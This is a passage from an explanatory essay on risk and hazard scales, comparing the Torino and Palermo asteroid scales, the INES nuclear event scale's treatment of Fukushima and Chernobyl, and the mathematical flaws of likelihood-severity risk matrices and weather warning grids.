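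A lunar impact could have affected the Earth. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on the search for the asteroid in old telescope images, cites research that found that debris from the impact could be a tangible hazard. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), written while the impact was still possible, said that it could have consequences for the Earth's entire population. Further observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 showed that the asteroid would pass about 21,000 kilometres from the Moon's surface. New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, dates the all-clear to 5 March 2026.

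### Apophis at level 4

Apophis is the only asteroid to have scored higher than 2024 YR4. It reached level 4 in December 2004 because of a possible impact on 13 April 2029. It stayed there for only a few days, until astronomers found it in images from earlier that year. The longer record of its path showed that it will pass safely in 2029.

The table compares the two at their peaks. The energy of Apophis is an estimate worked backwards from the Palermo value that ESA lists.

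| | 2024 YR4 | Apophis |
|---|---|---|
| Peak impact probability | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Diameter, as now known | about 60 m | about 335 m |
| Impact energy | 7.6 Mt | about 1,300 Mt |
| Expected energy | 0.24 Mt | about 36 Mt |
| Time until possible impact | 7.8 years | 24.3 years |
| Torino level | 3 | 4 |
| Palermo value | −0.18 | +1.07 |

Apophis and 2024 YR4 had nearly the same impact probability, but Apophis had about 150 times the expected energy, almost entirely because it is larger. It was only one Torino level higher. If both had been certain to hit, they would still have been one level apart, with 2024 YR4 at level 8 and Apophis at level 9.

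The two scales can also rank objects in opposite orders. In 2002 the asteroid 2002 NT7 had a Palermo value of +0.18, higher than 2024 YR4 ever had, but it only reached Torino level 1. Its size raised its Palermo value, but its impact probability was too low for a higher Torino level.

### The 2005 rewording

The Torino scale began to frighten people soon after astronomers adopted it. Binzel said in an interview that this was the opposite of what he had intended (Rayl, 2005, *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*). The main problem was the description printed beside each number. Level 1 originally covered "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers understood this as an instruction to track an object with a tiny chance of hitting, but members of the public thought it meant scientists were worried.

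Binzel and three colleagues published new descriptions of the levels in a 2004 book chapter, which *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* cites. The change became public knowledge in 2005. Level 1 became a routine discovery with "no unusual level of danger". Levels 2 to 4, previously described as meriting concern, now merited attention by astronomers. Binzel and his colleagues also stressed that further observations would most likely lower an object to level 0.

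The calculation stayed the same because the complaints that prompted the revision were about how people interpreted the numbers, not how the scale ranked asteroids. The original wording tried to address astronomers and the public at once, and Binzel said the new wording made clear when an object should interest each group. He had also paid attention to criticism that the US government's terrorism alert system didn't tell people what to do or when to worry.

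The rewording partly fixed the scale's failure to account for time. Encounters at levels 3 and 4 now merit public attention if they are less than ten years away. Two asteroids at level 3, one due in seven years and the other in ninety, have the same number but different advice. This difference is in the description, but a headline that gives only the level omits it.

The specialists' scale still uses the phrase that alarmed the public. NASA's explanation, *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, says that values between −2 and 0 "merit careful monitoring". Astronomers presumably still understand the words as Binzel first intended.

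### Whether to replace it with expected energy

Rewording the Torino scale did not remove the jumps in its chart. In February 2025, as the impact odds for 2024 YR4 collapsed, the blog post *Scaling Surprise in the Southern Skies* proposed replacing the scale with a "Turin Scale" based on expected energy. Level 1 would start at 0.01 Mt, and each further level at ten times the one before, up to 10 million Mt at level 10.

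The argument for the proposed scale is that Torino levels don't track danger or any other single quantity. A five-kilometre asteroid with a 98% chance of hitting gets a 7, while a 25-metre one with a 99% chance gets an 8, despite having roughly ten million times less energy. Levels 2 and 6 share a border, and at some points four or five levels meet. *2024 YR4* likewise calls the Torino scale "semi-arbitrary". The proposed scale would have no such jumps, and it would have moved the asteroid 2024 YR4 smoothly to level 2 at the peak and put Apophis at level 4.

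Chesley and colleagues considered expected energy an appropriate way to judge the human, economic and environmental threat of a single impact. They criticised the Torino scale for giving too little weight to very large impacts and perhaps raising unnecessary concern about smaller ones.

But the proposed scale has a serious problem for public warnings. The asteroid 2024 YR4 is capable of destroying a city. If astronomers had become certain that it would hit, its expected energy would have been 7.6 Mt, which is only level 3 out of 10 and one level higher than when it had a 3% chance of hitting. On the Torino scale, it would have risen from 3 to 8.

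Expected energy can be the same for situations that need completely different responses, just as expected loss was the same for hazards A and B. A certain 1 Mt impact and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a 100,000 Mt impact both have an expected energy of 1 Mt, so both would be at level 3 on the proposed scale. The first requires evacuating an area, while the second requires more telescope time. The Torino scale puts them at 8 and 1. Expected energy also differs from expected loss because the harm depends heavily on where the asteroid lands. The blog post put the chance that 2024 YR4 would affect a populated area, if it hit Earth, at less than 10%.

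In 2005, Binzel defended the Torino scale by arguing that the public shouldn't need a scientist to interpret the number. His argument was against specialist measures such as Palermo, not this proposal. He compared the scale to a "decoder ring", because someone has already worked out what each level means and written it down. He hoped people would learn to shrug at a 1, as they do at a magnitude 2 earthquake, though he expected this to take a long time. He also regarded the scales as complementary.

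In 2025 Binzel told Live Science that the outcome for 2024 YR4 was "pre-baked" into the description of level 3, which says that the level will most likely fall to 0. This is weaker evidence for the scale than it sounds, because at a probability of 3% any sensible description would have predicted a miss and been right 97% of the time. The blog post similarly criticizes astronomers for saying they weren't worried because they expected the probability to fall to zero, when there was still a 3% chance that it would rise to 100%.

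Binzel's argument is strongest for levels 8 to 10, where a separate band for certain collisions makes clear to people that an asteroid will hit. It does little to justify the jump from 2 to 6. Astronomers could add intermediate levels there or renumber the existing ones and still keep the band for certain collisions.

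## Why Fukushima and Chernobyl share level 7 on the nuclear event scale

Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious an accident is. Unlike the Torino scale, which rates collisions that will probably never happen, INES mostly rates events that have already happened, so likelihood plays only a small part in it. Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan in 2011, are the two accidents that have reached level 7, the highest. According to estimates Japan published when it rated Fukushima a 7, Chernobyl released 8 to 14 times as much radioactive material.

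Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed the scale in 1990. They aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below and to separate smaller accidents clearly from Chernobyl. The current rules are in the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents", levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and events with no safety significance are rated 0.

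### Three assessments and one rating

Officials usually rate the events that happen in their own country. They assess three areas, each with its own maximum:

- **People and the environment:** how much radioactive material escaped, or how much radiation people received. This area can reach level 7.
- **Barriers and controls:** damage or contamination inside a major nuclear site, such as melted fuel that stays within the reactor building. This area can reach level 5.
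- **Defence in depth:** failures of safety systems or procedures that did no actual harm. This area can reach level 3.

The highest of the three becomes the rating, which makes INES an example of the worst-criterion rule.

Likelihood affects the rating mainly through defence in depth. A nuclear plant has several layers of protection, and an event that removes some of them makes an accident more likely even if nobody gets hurt. For a running reactor, officials consider how badly the safety systems had degraded, whether anything happened that required them to work, and how likely that was. They can add a level for problems such as a poor safety culture. But the maximum rating for defence in depth is 3, so even the closest near miss ranks below an accident. A 1989 fire that knocked out safety systems at the Vandellós plant in Spain received a 3.

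The barriers area exists partly because defence in depth ratings stop at 3. If a reactor core melts but the building around it holds, people outside receive very little radiation, and without the barriers area the accident would only get a 3. Under the barriers rules, an accident that melts more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel gets a 5. The IAEA works through a case that closely matches the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. More than 10% of the fuel melted, but the highest possible dose outside the site was 0.8 millisieverts, about a third of what an average person receives from natural sources in a year. The accident gets a 5 for barriers and nothing for people and the environment.

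Radiation deaths also affect an event's level. One death puts it at level 4 or higher, more than three at level 5, and more than 30 at level 6. The rules for doses and deaths stop at level 6, so an accident can reach level 7 only through the amount of radioactive material it releases.

The same rating can therefore describe very different accidents. Three Mile Island is rated level 5 because of damage inside the plant, and the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, England, because of the radioactive material it released. The 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, is also rated level 5, but entirely because of the deaths it caused. Two people broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source that they had taken for scrap, and the radiation killed four people. The release was far too small even for level 4.

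### Converting a release to iodine-131

Officials measure a release in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of radioactive decays per second. Some isotopes do far more harm per decay than others, so officials convert each one to the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. The IAEA calls the choice of iodine-131 "somewhat arbitrary", but it suited a scale originally designed for power plants, where iodine-131 is usually one of the more important isotopes released.

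The conversion adds up two doses to an adult. One comes from breathing in the radioactive material as it passes, and the other from the material that settles on the ground, over the next 50 years. For equal concentrations in the air, the doses in trillionths of a sievert are:

| Isotope | Breathing | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 2.44 | 2.70 | 5.14 |
| Caesium-137 | 12.9 | 195 | 208 |

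The scale counts one terabecquerel of caesium-137 as 40 of iodine-131, the rounded ratio of their dose values, 208 and 5.14. Most of the difference comes from radioactive material that settles on the ground. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, while caesium-137 takes about 30 years. One terabecquerel of plutonium-239 counts as 10,000 of iodine-131, and noble gases such as xenon count as effectively zero.

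The calculation leaves out contaminated food because the IAEA assumes governments will ban it before it can do much harm. The converted figure is therefore a better guide to harm in countries that act quickly.

The table shows the release bands for the accident levels. The IAEA worded the definitions loosely because early estimates of a release can only be rough, but it suggests approximate boundaries to keep ratings consistent.

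| Level | Official wording (TBq of iodine-131 equivalent) | Suggested range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tens to hundreds | Up to 500 |
| 5 | Hundreds to thousands | 500 to 5,000 |
| 6 | Thousands to tens of thousands | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| 7 | More than several tens of thousands | Over 50,000 |

### Two releases far above the threshold

The IAEA's figures for Chernobyl include the following isotopes:

1. Iodine-131: 1,800,000 TBq × 1 = 1,800,000
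2. Caesium-137: 85,000 TBq × 40 = 3,400,000
3. Strontium-90: 10,000 TBq × 20 = 200,000

Chernobyl's total release was equivalent to 5.4 million TBq of iodine-131. Iodine and caesium alone account for 5.2 million, the figure Japan used for Chernobyl in 2011.

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency estimated that Fukushima released 130,000 TBq of iodine-131 and 6,100 TBq of caesium-137, according to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7*. The caesium counts as 244,000 TBq of iodine-131, so the total is 374,000 TBq, which the agency rounded to 370,000. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government panel, estimated a total of 630,000 TBq.

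| | Fukushima, lower estimate | Fukushima, higher estimate | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release (TBq of iodine-131 equivalent) | 370,000 | 630,000 | 5,200,000 |
| Multiple of the level 7 threshold | 7 | 13 | 104 |
| INES level | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Level if the tenfold bands continued | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Chernobyl released 14 times as much radioactivity as Fukushima by the lower estimate of Fukushima's release, and about 8 times as much by the higher one. The scale's designers intended a gap of that size to separate two accidents by about one level. But level 7 has no upper limit, and its threshold is only about 1% of Chernobyl's release. If the bands had continued in tenfold steps, level 8 would start at 500,000 TBq and level 9 at 5 million, and Chernobyl would be one or two levels above Fukushima.

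The open-ended top level let Japan's officials announce a rating for Fukushima without first settling the 70% difference between two government bodies' estimates, since both were far above the threshold. If the scale had a level 8 that began between the two estimates, the bodies would have disagreed about the level as well.

### A month at level 5

The earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima on 11 March 2011. According to Albright and Walrond's *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, the Japanese regulator first rated the accident at level 4. On 18 March it rated the reactors separately, with units 1, 2 and 3 each at level 5 and unit 4 at level 3. On 12 April it treated the first three as a single event and gave that event a provisional 7.

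The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* tried to correct the impression that the upgrade meant the plant had suddenly become more dangerous. Conditions at the plant had not changed, and radiation around it was gradually falling. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) likewise attributed the upgrade to new data on the release. Most of the radioactive material that justified a 7 had escaped in the first days, before the public rating reached 5.

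Fukushima's rating stayed at 5 for so long partly because each area of the scale has a maximum level. Officials can rate an accident at level 5 as soon as they have reason to think that a few per cent of a core has melted, but damage inside the plant can't raise the rating further, no matter how many cores melt or how completely. A rating of 6 or 7 requires an estimate of how much radioactive material escaped. At Fukushima, the regulator had to calculate this from an analysis of the state of the reactors, according to its statement in International Business Times' *IAEA*.

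Officials might have been able to apply the release criteria to Fukushima sooner. Greenpeace (2011) had already done so in a report dated 25 March, on the grounds that releases can be estimated more precisely than doses. The IAEA tells officials to publish a provisional rating based on what has happened so far and to revise it later, so it expects some early ratings to be too low. But few people who hear a rating of 5 on the news will know that officials have not yet estimated the release.

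Rating the reactors separately also made the accident look smaller, because three level 5 ratings can't be added to give a higher level on an ordinal scale. Albright and Walrond objected that the radioactivity from the different buildings was a collective hazard.

Combining Fukushima's three reactors into one event can't have been the reason for its level 7 rating. If they released 370,000 TBq between them, at least one must have released 123,000 TBq or more, well over the 50,000 TBq threshold for level 7. Combining reactors can change the rating when the releases are smaller. Three reactors that each released 20,000 TBq would count as three level 6 accidents if officials rated them separately, but as one event they would total 60,000 TBq and reach level 7.

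### The harm from each accident

Chernobyl and Fukushima differ even more in deaths than in the amount of radioactive material released. UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, counted 134 plant staff and emergency workers with acute radiation sickness after Chernobyl, of whom 28 died within months. More than 6,000 people who were children or teenagers at the time later developed thyroid cancer, and UNSCEAR thinks contaminated milk probably caused a substantial share of these cases. The iodine conversion leaves out this kind of harm. At Fukushima nobody developed acute radiation sickness, and UNSCEAR has found no health effects among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation.

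Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and roughly 220,000 more in later years, while the Fukushima accident displaced over 100,000. Dozens of Japanese hospital patients died during the evacuation or soon after it. These deaths could not affect the INES rating, because the scale counts only harm from radiation.

Doses also varied from place to place. Kyodo News' *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011) reported early estimates ranging from under 1 millisievert to 100 or more within 20 kilometres of the Fukushima plant. A single level for the whole accident doesn't show where in that range a particular village fell.

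The IAEA had a good reason to base the upper levels on the release. If an evacuation works, people receive small doses even from a very serious accident, and a rating based on doses would make the accident look minor. In one of the IAEA's examples, police clear everyone within two kilometres of a damaged reactor and nobody receives more than 1 millisievert. The accident is still rated 4, partly because the release was equivalent to 42 TBq of iodine-131. A rating based on the release is reasonable for showing how badly the plant failed, but it is much less informative about how many people the accident hurt. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear weapons policy, compared the releases from several accidents on the day of Fukushima's upgrade and expressed doubt that release was the right measure.

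### Criticism of the shared level

The public description of level 7 refers to a major release with "widespread health and environmental effects". The day after the upgrade, Understanding Uncertainty's *A disastrous piece of risk communication?*, an article on a University of Cambridge website, complained that this phrase had little relation to the technical definition, which only concerns the quantity released.

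That is slightly unfair, because the IAEA does expect a release of this size to cause health effects over a wide area. It calls them "stochastic" effects, meaning a small increase in each person's chance of illnesses such as cancer. Such an increase can be real and still be too small to detect in the statistics. But members of the public who read "widespread health effects" next to the name Chernobyl would probably imagine something much worse.

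The article also criticised the Japanese government's press release, *INES Rating on the Events* (2011), from the industry ministry, METI. INES is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. The IAEA asks officials to report confirmed health effects, the number of people exposed and any protective measures. The press release gave figures in terabecquerels instead and did not mention health. Its second sentence did include the most important comparison, that the radioactive release was about 10% of Chernobyl's. Kyodo's report included this too, but its headline said "same as Chernobyl".

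Another complaint is that countries apply the scale inconsistently. David Ropeik, commenting on the Cambridge article, wrote that an accident could be a 5 in one country and a 7 in another, because each country rates its own events and can choose how closely to follow the guidance. Fukushima's reactor-by-reactor ratings show how much room there is for judgment. The IAEA admits that consistency is hard to ensure at the boundary between 0 and 1, and it advises against using INES to compare safety between countries.

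The IAEA's general defence is that INES is a tool for prompt communication. It tells governments not to base emergency action on the scale, and they decide on evacuations under their own plans. Fukushima's rating was too low for a month, but this need not have delayed any protection, whereas the WHO's phase 6 triggered vaccine contracts. Emergency planning also doesn't require the scale to separate Fukushima from Chernobyl, since the IAEA considers sheltering and evacuation very likely at both level 6 and level 7.

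This is a decent answer to the complaint about delay but a weak one to the complaint about the top level. If INES is meant to put accidents in perspective for the public, it matters that people drew the wrong comparison. The designers wanted to keep lesser accidents apart from Chernobyl, and they succeeded with Three Mile Island but not with Fukushima.

Fukushima does not seem to have led to new rating criteria. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a guide from the Australian radiation regulator ARPANSA, still refers users to the 2008 edition of the scale's manual, which was in force when Japan made its ratings.

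### Smythe's magnitude scale

In *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, David Smythe (2011), an emeritus professor of geophysics at the University of Glasgow, proposed a scale with no top level. He argued that INES mixes magnitude with intensity, which earthquake scientists keep separate. An earthquake has one magnitude, which measures its size, but its intensity, which measures the shaking, differs from town to town. Smythe's scale would measure the size of a nuclear accident, and he suggested that a revised INES could measure the dose at a particular place and time.

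His formula for the size is:

M = log₁₀(20 × R)

Here R is the release to the atmosphere in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. Each whole step in M means ten times the release, as with the INES bands. The 20 lines the two scales up so that 500 TBq, the top of INES level 4, has a magnitude of exactly 4. INES level 7 starts at magnitude 6. The two accidents come out as follows:

- Fukushima, lower estimate: log₁₀(20 × 370,000) = 6.9
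- Fukushima, higher estimate: log₁₀(20 × 630,000) = 7.1
- Chernobyl: log₁₀(20 × 5,200,000) = 8.0

The scale shows the difference between the two accidents that INES loses, and uncertainty in the release estimates changes the magnitude little. Smythe (2011) reports in *Appendix* that the Japanese regulator raised its estimate to 770,000 TBq in June 2011 and that a research group arrived at 1,592,000 TBq in October. The October figure is more than four times the initial estimate but raises the magnitude only from 6.9 to 7.5. It would also mean that Chernobyl's release was about three times Fukushima's, not 8 to 14 times.

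Smythe thinks the public would understand the numbers easily because it is used to earthquake magnitudes. But many people would presumably miss the tenfold difference between 7.0 and 8.0, as readers of other scales do when the steps are uneven.

Smythe also used the scale to argue that catastrophic accidents happen more often than INES suggests. He calculated magnitudes for 33 accidents and found four far larger than the rest: Chernobyl at 8.0, Three Mile Island at 7.9, Fukushima at 7.5 and the 1957 waste tank explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union at 7.3. The next largest was 5.2. He concluded that the world should expect a catastrophe every 12 to 15 years.

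Smythe's result depends on his figures for Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, which are much higher than the IAEA's. For Three Mile Island he used 3.7 million TBq, based on claims that the official figure was far too low. But the release was almost entirely noble gas, which counts as zero in the conversion his own formula requires. He did discount the noble gases when he rated a 1999 accident at Tokaimura, in Japan. For Kyshtym he used 1 million TBq, while the IAEA's worked example of a very similar accident comes to 20,500 TBq, or magnitude 5.6. With the IAEA's figures, the only accidents above magnitude 6 are Chernobyl and Fukushima, the two that INES puts at level 7, and the gap Smythe found is no longer empty.

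Smythe's formula leaves out a lot that INES includes. Two workers died at Tokaimura, which INES rates 4, but Smythe gives it a magnitude of 1.6 because very little escaped from the building. A core that melts inside an intact building has almost no magnitude, and neither does a near miss. Radioactive water that runs into the sea doesn't count either, because Smythe had no simple way to convert water contamination. He acknowledged that magnitude can't predict doses or health effects, which depend on factors such as the weather and how many people live nearby.

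The scale would also have been no quicker than INES at Fukushima. A magnitude requires an estimate of the release, and the Japanese government took a month to publish one. Officials using INES at least gave the public a 4 and then a 5 in the meantime, because they could rate the reactor damage before they knew how much radioactive material had escaped.

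## Grids of likelihood against severity

Nuclear regulators mostly rate accidents after they happen, but weather forecasters and safety engineers assess events that may never happen, and many of them use a risk matrix. The level depends on the cell where the hazard's likelihood and severity meet. Some matrices print a colour in each cell, while others number the rows and columns and multiply the two numbers. The Torino chart is also a grid, but some of its boundaries slope. An ordinary risk matrix has only horizontal and vertical boundaries, which causes most of its errors.

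### Two hazards in the wrong order

Suppose a 5 by 5 grid has likelihood and severity scales that both run from 0 to 1. A severity of 1 means the worst loss its designers considered, say 1,000 deaths. Each row and column covers a range of 0.2, and the score is the row number times the column number. The table compares two new hazards, C and D.

| | Hazard C | Hazard D |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.21 | 0.39 |
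| Row | 2 | 2 |
| Severity | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Column | 4 | 3 |
| Score | 8 | 6 |
| Expected loss | 0.128 | 0.230 |

The grid ranks C above D, although D's expected loss is 230 deaths and C's is 128. D is nearly twice as likely as C, but both likelihoods are in row 2, so the difference doesn't affect the score. The two severities are almost equal, but the line at 0.6 falls between them, so C ranks higher.

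The scores can mislead even more at the edges of the grid. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.01 and a severity of 0.9 scores 5, while a hazard with a likelihood and severity of 0.19 each scores 1, even though its expected loss is four times as large.

### Cox's three rules

The risk analyst Tony Cox studied which colourings of a grid could avoid the worst of these errors. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, set out the mathematics, and the blog post Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the proofs step by step. Cox took expected loss as the true size of a risk and proposed three rules for a grid whose lowest cells are green and highest cells are red:

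- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every hazard in a green cell.
- Betweenness: if likelihood and severity both rise and take a hazard from green to red, it must pass through a cell of another colour on the way.
- Consistent colouring: hazards with the same expected loss have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal expected loss are curves, so Cox enforced it only for red and green. A cell may have an in-between colour only if it lies between red and green cells or its expected losses overlap with both.

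Under weak consistency, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. On the 5 by 5 grid, the middle cell covers expected losses from 0.16 to 0.36, and the cell to its right covers 0.24 to 0.48. Neighbouring cells always overlap, so if one were green and the other red, some green hazards would be worse than some red ones. Weak consistency also rules out red in the bottom row and the left column, because those cells contain likelihoods or severities close to zero, so some of their hazards have almost no expected loss.

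Together, the rules imply Cox's theorem. Every cell in the left column and the bottom row must be green, and no cell in the second column or the second row from the bottom can be red. A 4 by 4 grid with three colours can then look only like this:

| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5–0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
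| 0.25–0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

A 2 by 2 grid has no valid colouring, and a 3 by 3 grid has only one, with five green cells, three yellow and one red.

Even a valid grid can rank hazards in the wrong order. On the 4 by 4 grid, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.24 and a severity of 1 is green, while one with 0.26 for both is yellow, although the green hazard's expected loss is more than three times as high. The colours guarantee the right order only when one hazard is red and the other green. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, this is true of 22% of pairs, or 12% on the 3 by 3 grid. According to Cox, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of pairs.

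Many matrices in use don't follow the rules. *Risk management*, an article in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, reports that most of the oil-industry papers its reviewers examined coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones. The Flood Forecasting Centre's grid also breaks the theorem's rules, because it colours a severe impact at least yellow even in the least likely row.

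This isn't necessarily a flaw in the flood grid. Cox's rules assume that expected loss is the right measure of risk. Kaplan and Garrick object that expected loss equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, which gives designers a reason to colour the rare disaster higher. But designers who claim that their colours track likelihood times severity have to accept the theorem.

### Doing worse than chance

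Cox's most serious criticism concerns hazards that become less likely as they become more severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his example, a 2 by 2 grid on which a hazard is low risk if both ratings are low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise. Likelihood always equals a constant, here 0.75, minus severity, and the line between low and high is at 0.5.

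| Severity | Likelihood | Level on the grid | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

When likelihood and severity have a fixed sum, their product, the expected loss, is largest when they are equal. The greatest expected losses in this example are therefore in the middle, where the grid rates hazards low. Every hazard rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every hazard rated low, so the grid ranks these pairs less accurately than random ordering, which would get about half of them right.

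Vatanpour and colleagues note that this pattern is common in practice, because organisations work hardest to make the most harmful events rare. They tested the problem on twelve infections transmitted by donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still put the riskier infections in the higher category. The two infections rated medium had risk values of 40 and 90, while the ten rated low ranged from 0.003 to 3.

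The researchers could produce the reversal only by adding four invented infections, based on a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of the four were rated medium with risk values of 0.21 and 0.5, far below the value of 10 that the same curve gives for a real infection rated low. This confirms that the error can happen, but twelve infections are too few to show much about how often it does. Their matrix also used steps of ten on both axes, which probably made reversals less likely.

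### The fuel leak

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, works through another of Cox's examples, which compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week.

1. The small leak loses 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds.
2. The large leak loses 10 pounds a week.

Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small leak would count as negligible in severity, which makes it a medium risk. The large one would count as marginal or critical, which makes it a high risk, although it loses less than a fifth as much fuel as the small one.

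The ranking goes wrong because the top frequency category has no upper limit. The small leak happens 840 times as often as the large one, but both are in the same row. The large leak is 160 times as big, and the two are in different columns.

The example assumes that harm depends on the total amount of fuel lost. That is reasonable for soil or groundwater pollution. But ten pounds in one puddle is a much greater fire hazard than an ounce that evaporates before the next drip, so the standard's ranking could be right if the concern were fire.

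### The case for using matrices anyway

Supporters of matrices often accept Cox's mathematics but value the tool for other reasons. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, says that matrices can keep a workshop on track, direct decision-makers to the highest risks and prompt robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He also warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings.

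Grids plausibly improve discussion, but the benefit comes more from the meeting than from the grid. A group that had to agree on a probability and a loss for each hazard would have much the same conversation, and would end up with numbers it could multiply. The discussion also doesn't help people who later see only the colour.

A stronger reply is that better bins remove many of the errors. Suppose each row and column covers a range ten times as high as the one before, and the score is the row number plus the column number. Each cell then covers a hundredfold range of expected loss, which is very coarse. But if two risks have scores that differ by two or more, the one with the higher score always has the higher expected loss. This isn't true of the equal bins in the 5 by 5 grid, because their lowest row and column extend to zero.

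If each row and column covered a tenfold range and frequency had no cap, the small fuel leak would be about three rows above the large one and about two columns to its left. The small leak would therefore usually rank higher. Cox's rule against red cells in the bottom row would also no longer hold, because it depends on that row extending down to zero frequency.

Good bins don't help if people disagree about which one a hazard belongs in. Cox pointed out that two users can give opposite ratings to the same risks. In Krisper's example from car safety, one level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It isn't clear which level a situation met six times a year belongs in.

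Krisper would abandon matrices. He recommends estimating a plausible range for each input, simulating many outcomes from those ranges, and comparing the resulting curve of possible losses with the loss an organisation is willing to accept. This is close to Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, and it shows the uncertainty that a matrix cell hides. It also takes more work and skill, and the ranges are still guesses when there is little data. Vatanpour and colleagues instead think matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

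### How people read the National Risk Register's matrix

The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the main threats to the country, places each threat on a 5 by 5 matrix. Its likelihood bands rise fivefold at each step, from under 0.2% to over 25%. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments on how well the public understands this kind of grid.

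In the first, 1,426 adults, matched to the UK population by age and sex, saw invented flood risks in one of four formats: a standard grid, a grid with square cells, a grid whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph. They answered eight simple questions, such as how likely a risk was, and 18 harder ones that required comparing risks, such as which of several had fallen most in likelihood.

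People could read a position off the grid but had trouble comparing positions. The average score on the simple questions was between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8 in every format. On the comparisons, it was 7.6 out of 18 for the standard grid, 7.2 for square cells, 7.8 for growing cells and 7.2 for text. Only the grid with growing cells did significantly better than text, and the difference was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the numbers on the axes. Some participants saw levels labelled 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times the one before. The average comparison score was 7.6 out of 18 with the 1 to 5 labels and 10.4 with the 1 to 625 labels. The advantage remained after the researchers excluded questions that people could answer straight from the labels. Changing the shape of the cells again made little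 difference.

The result fits the concern about ordinal scales, because people who see 1 to 5 apparently assume equal steps even after being told otherwise. However, fivefold labels would be hard to justify on the real register. Its likelihood bands rise fivefold, but its impact levels are only ranked, so a label of 625 would imply that a catastrophe is exactly five times as bad as the level below. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers could make a rough assessment look precise, though they consider vague words a greater danger.

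Participants also slightly preferred reducing a risk's impact to reducing its likelihood, whichever format they saw. Either change lowered the risk by one level, so with fivefold steps both cut the expected loss equally. Participants were members of the public who saw only one or two risks on each grid, and too few had used matrices before for the results to show how professionals would do.

The researchers' leaflet, the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, notes that the 2020 National Risk Register used a grid with growing cells. It also reports later studies in which coloured cells biased people towards changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias, so experience with numbers may not protect professionals from it. The leaflet recommends avoiding colour when a matrix is meant to inform people. According to *Color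 and Risk Evaluation*, colour can still be useful when a matrix shows the level at which someone should act, as weather warnings do.

### The Met Office's ticked cell

The Met Office shows a small copy of its likelihood and impact grid with each weather warning, with a tick in the cell that determined the warning's colour. Readers who notice the grid can see the two ratings that the colour combines.

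Readers only have to read the tick's position on a grid, not compare distances between cells. Participants in the Cambridge experiments were good at reading a single position. But people who see only the colour in a headline miss the tick.

A single tick also can't show more than one possible outcome of a storm. Forecasters may think moderate disruption is likely and extreme disruption is unlikely but possible, which belong in different cells.

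### A warning level from several cells

Taggart and Wilke, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, credit the Met Office with pioneering warning matrices. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), they examine the grid the Met Office used before the change of October 2026 and find several problems with how such matrices work. They propose a method that uses all the possible outcomes.

The bottom row of the Met Office grid, for the lowest likelihood category, included some yellow cells. The published definition of that category was any likelihood under 20%, with no minimum. There is always some tiny chance of severe weather, so a literal reading would keep the country under a permanent yellow warning. In practice, forecasters required a small positive likelihood before they issued one.

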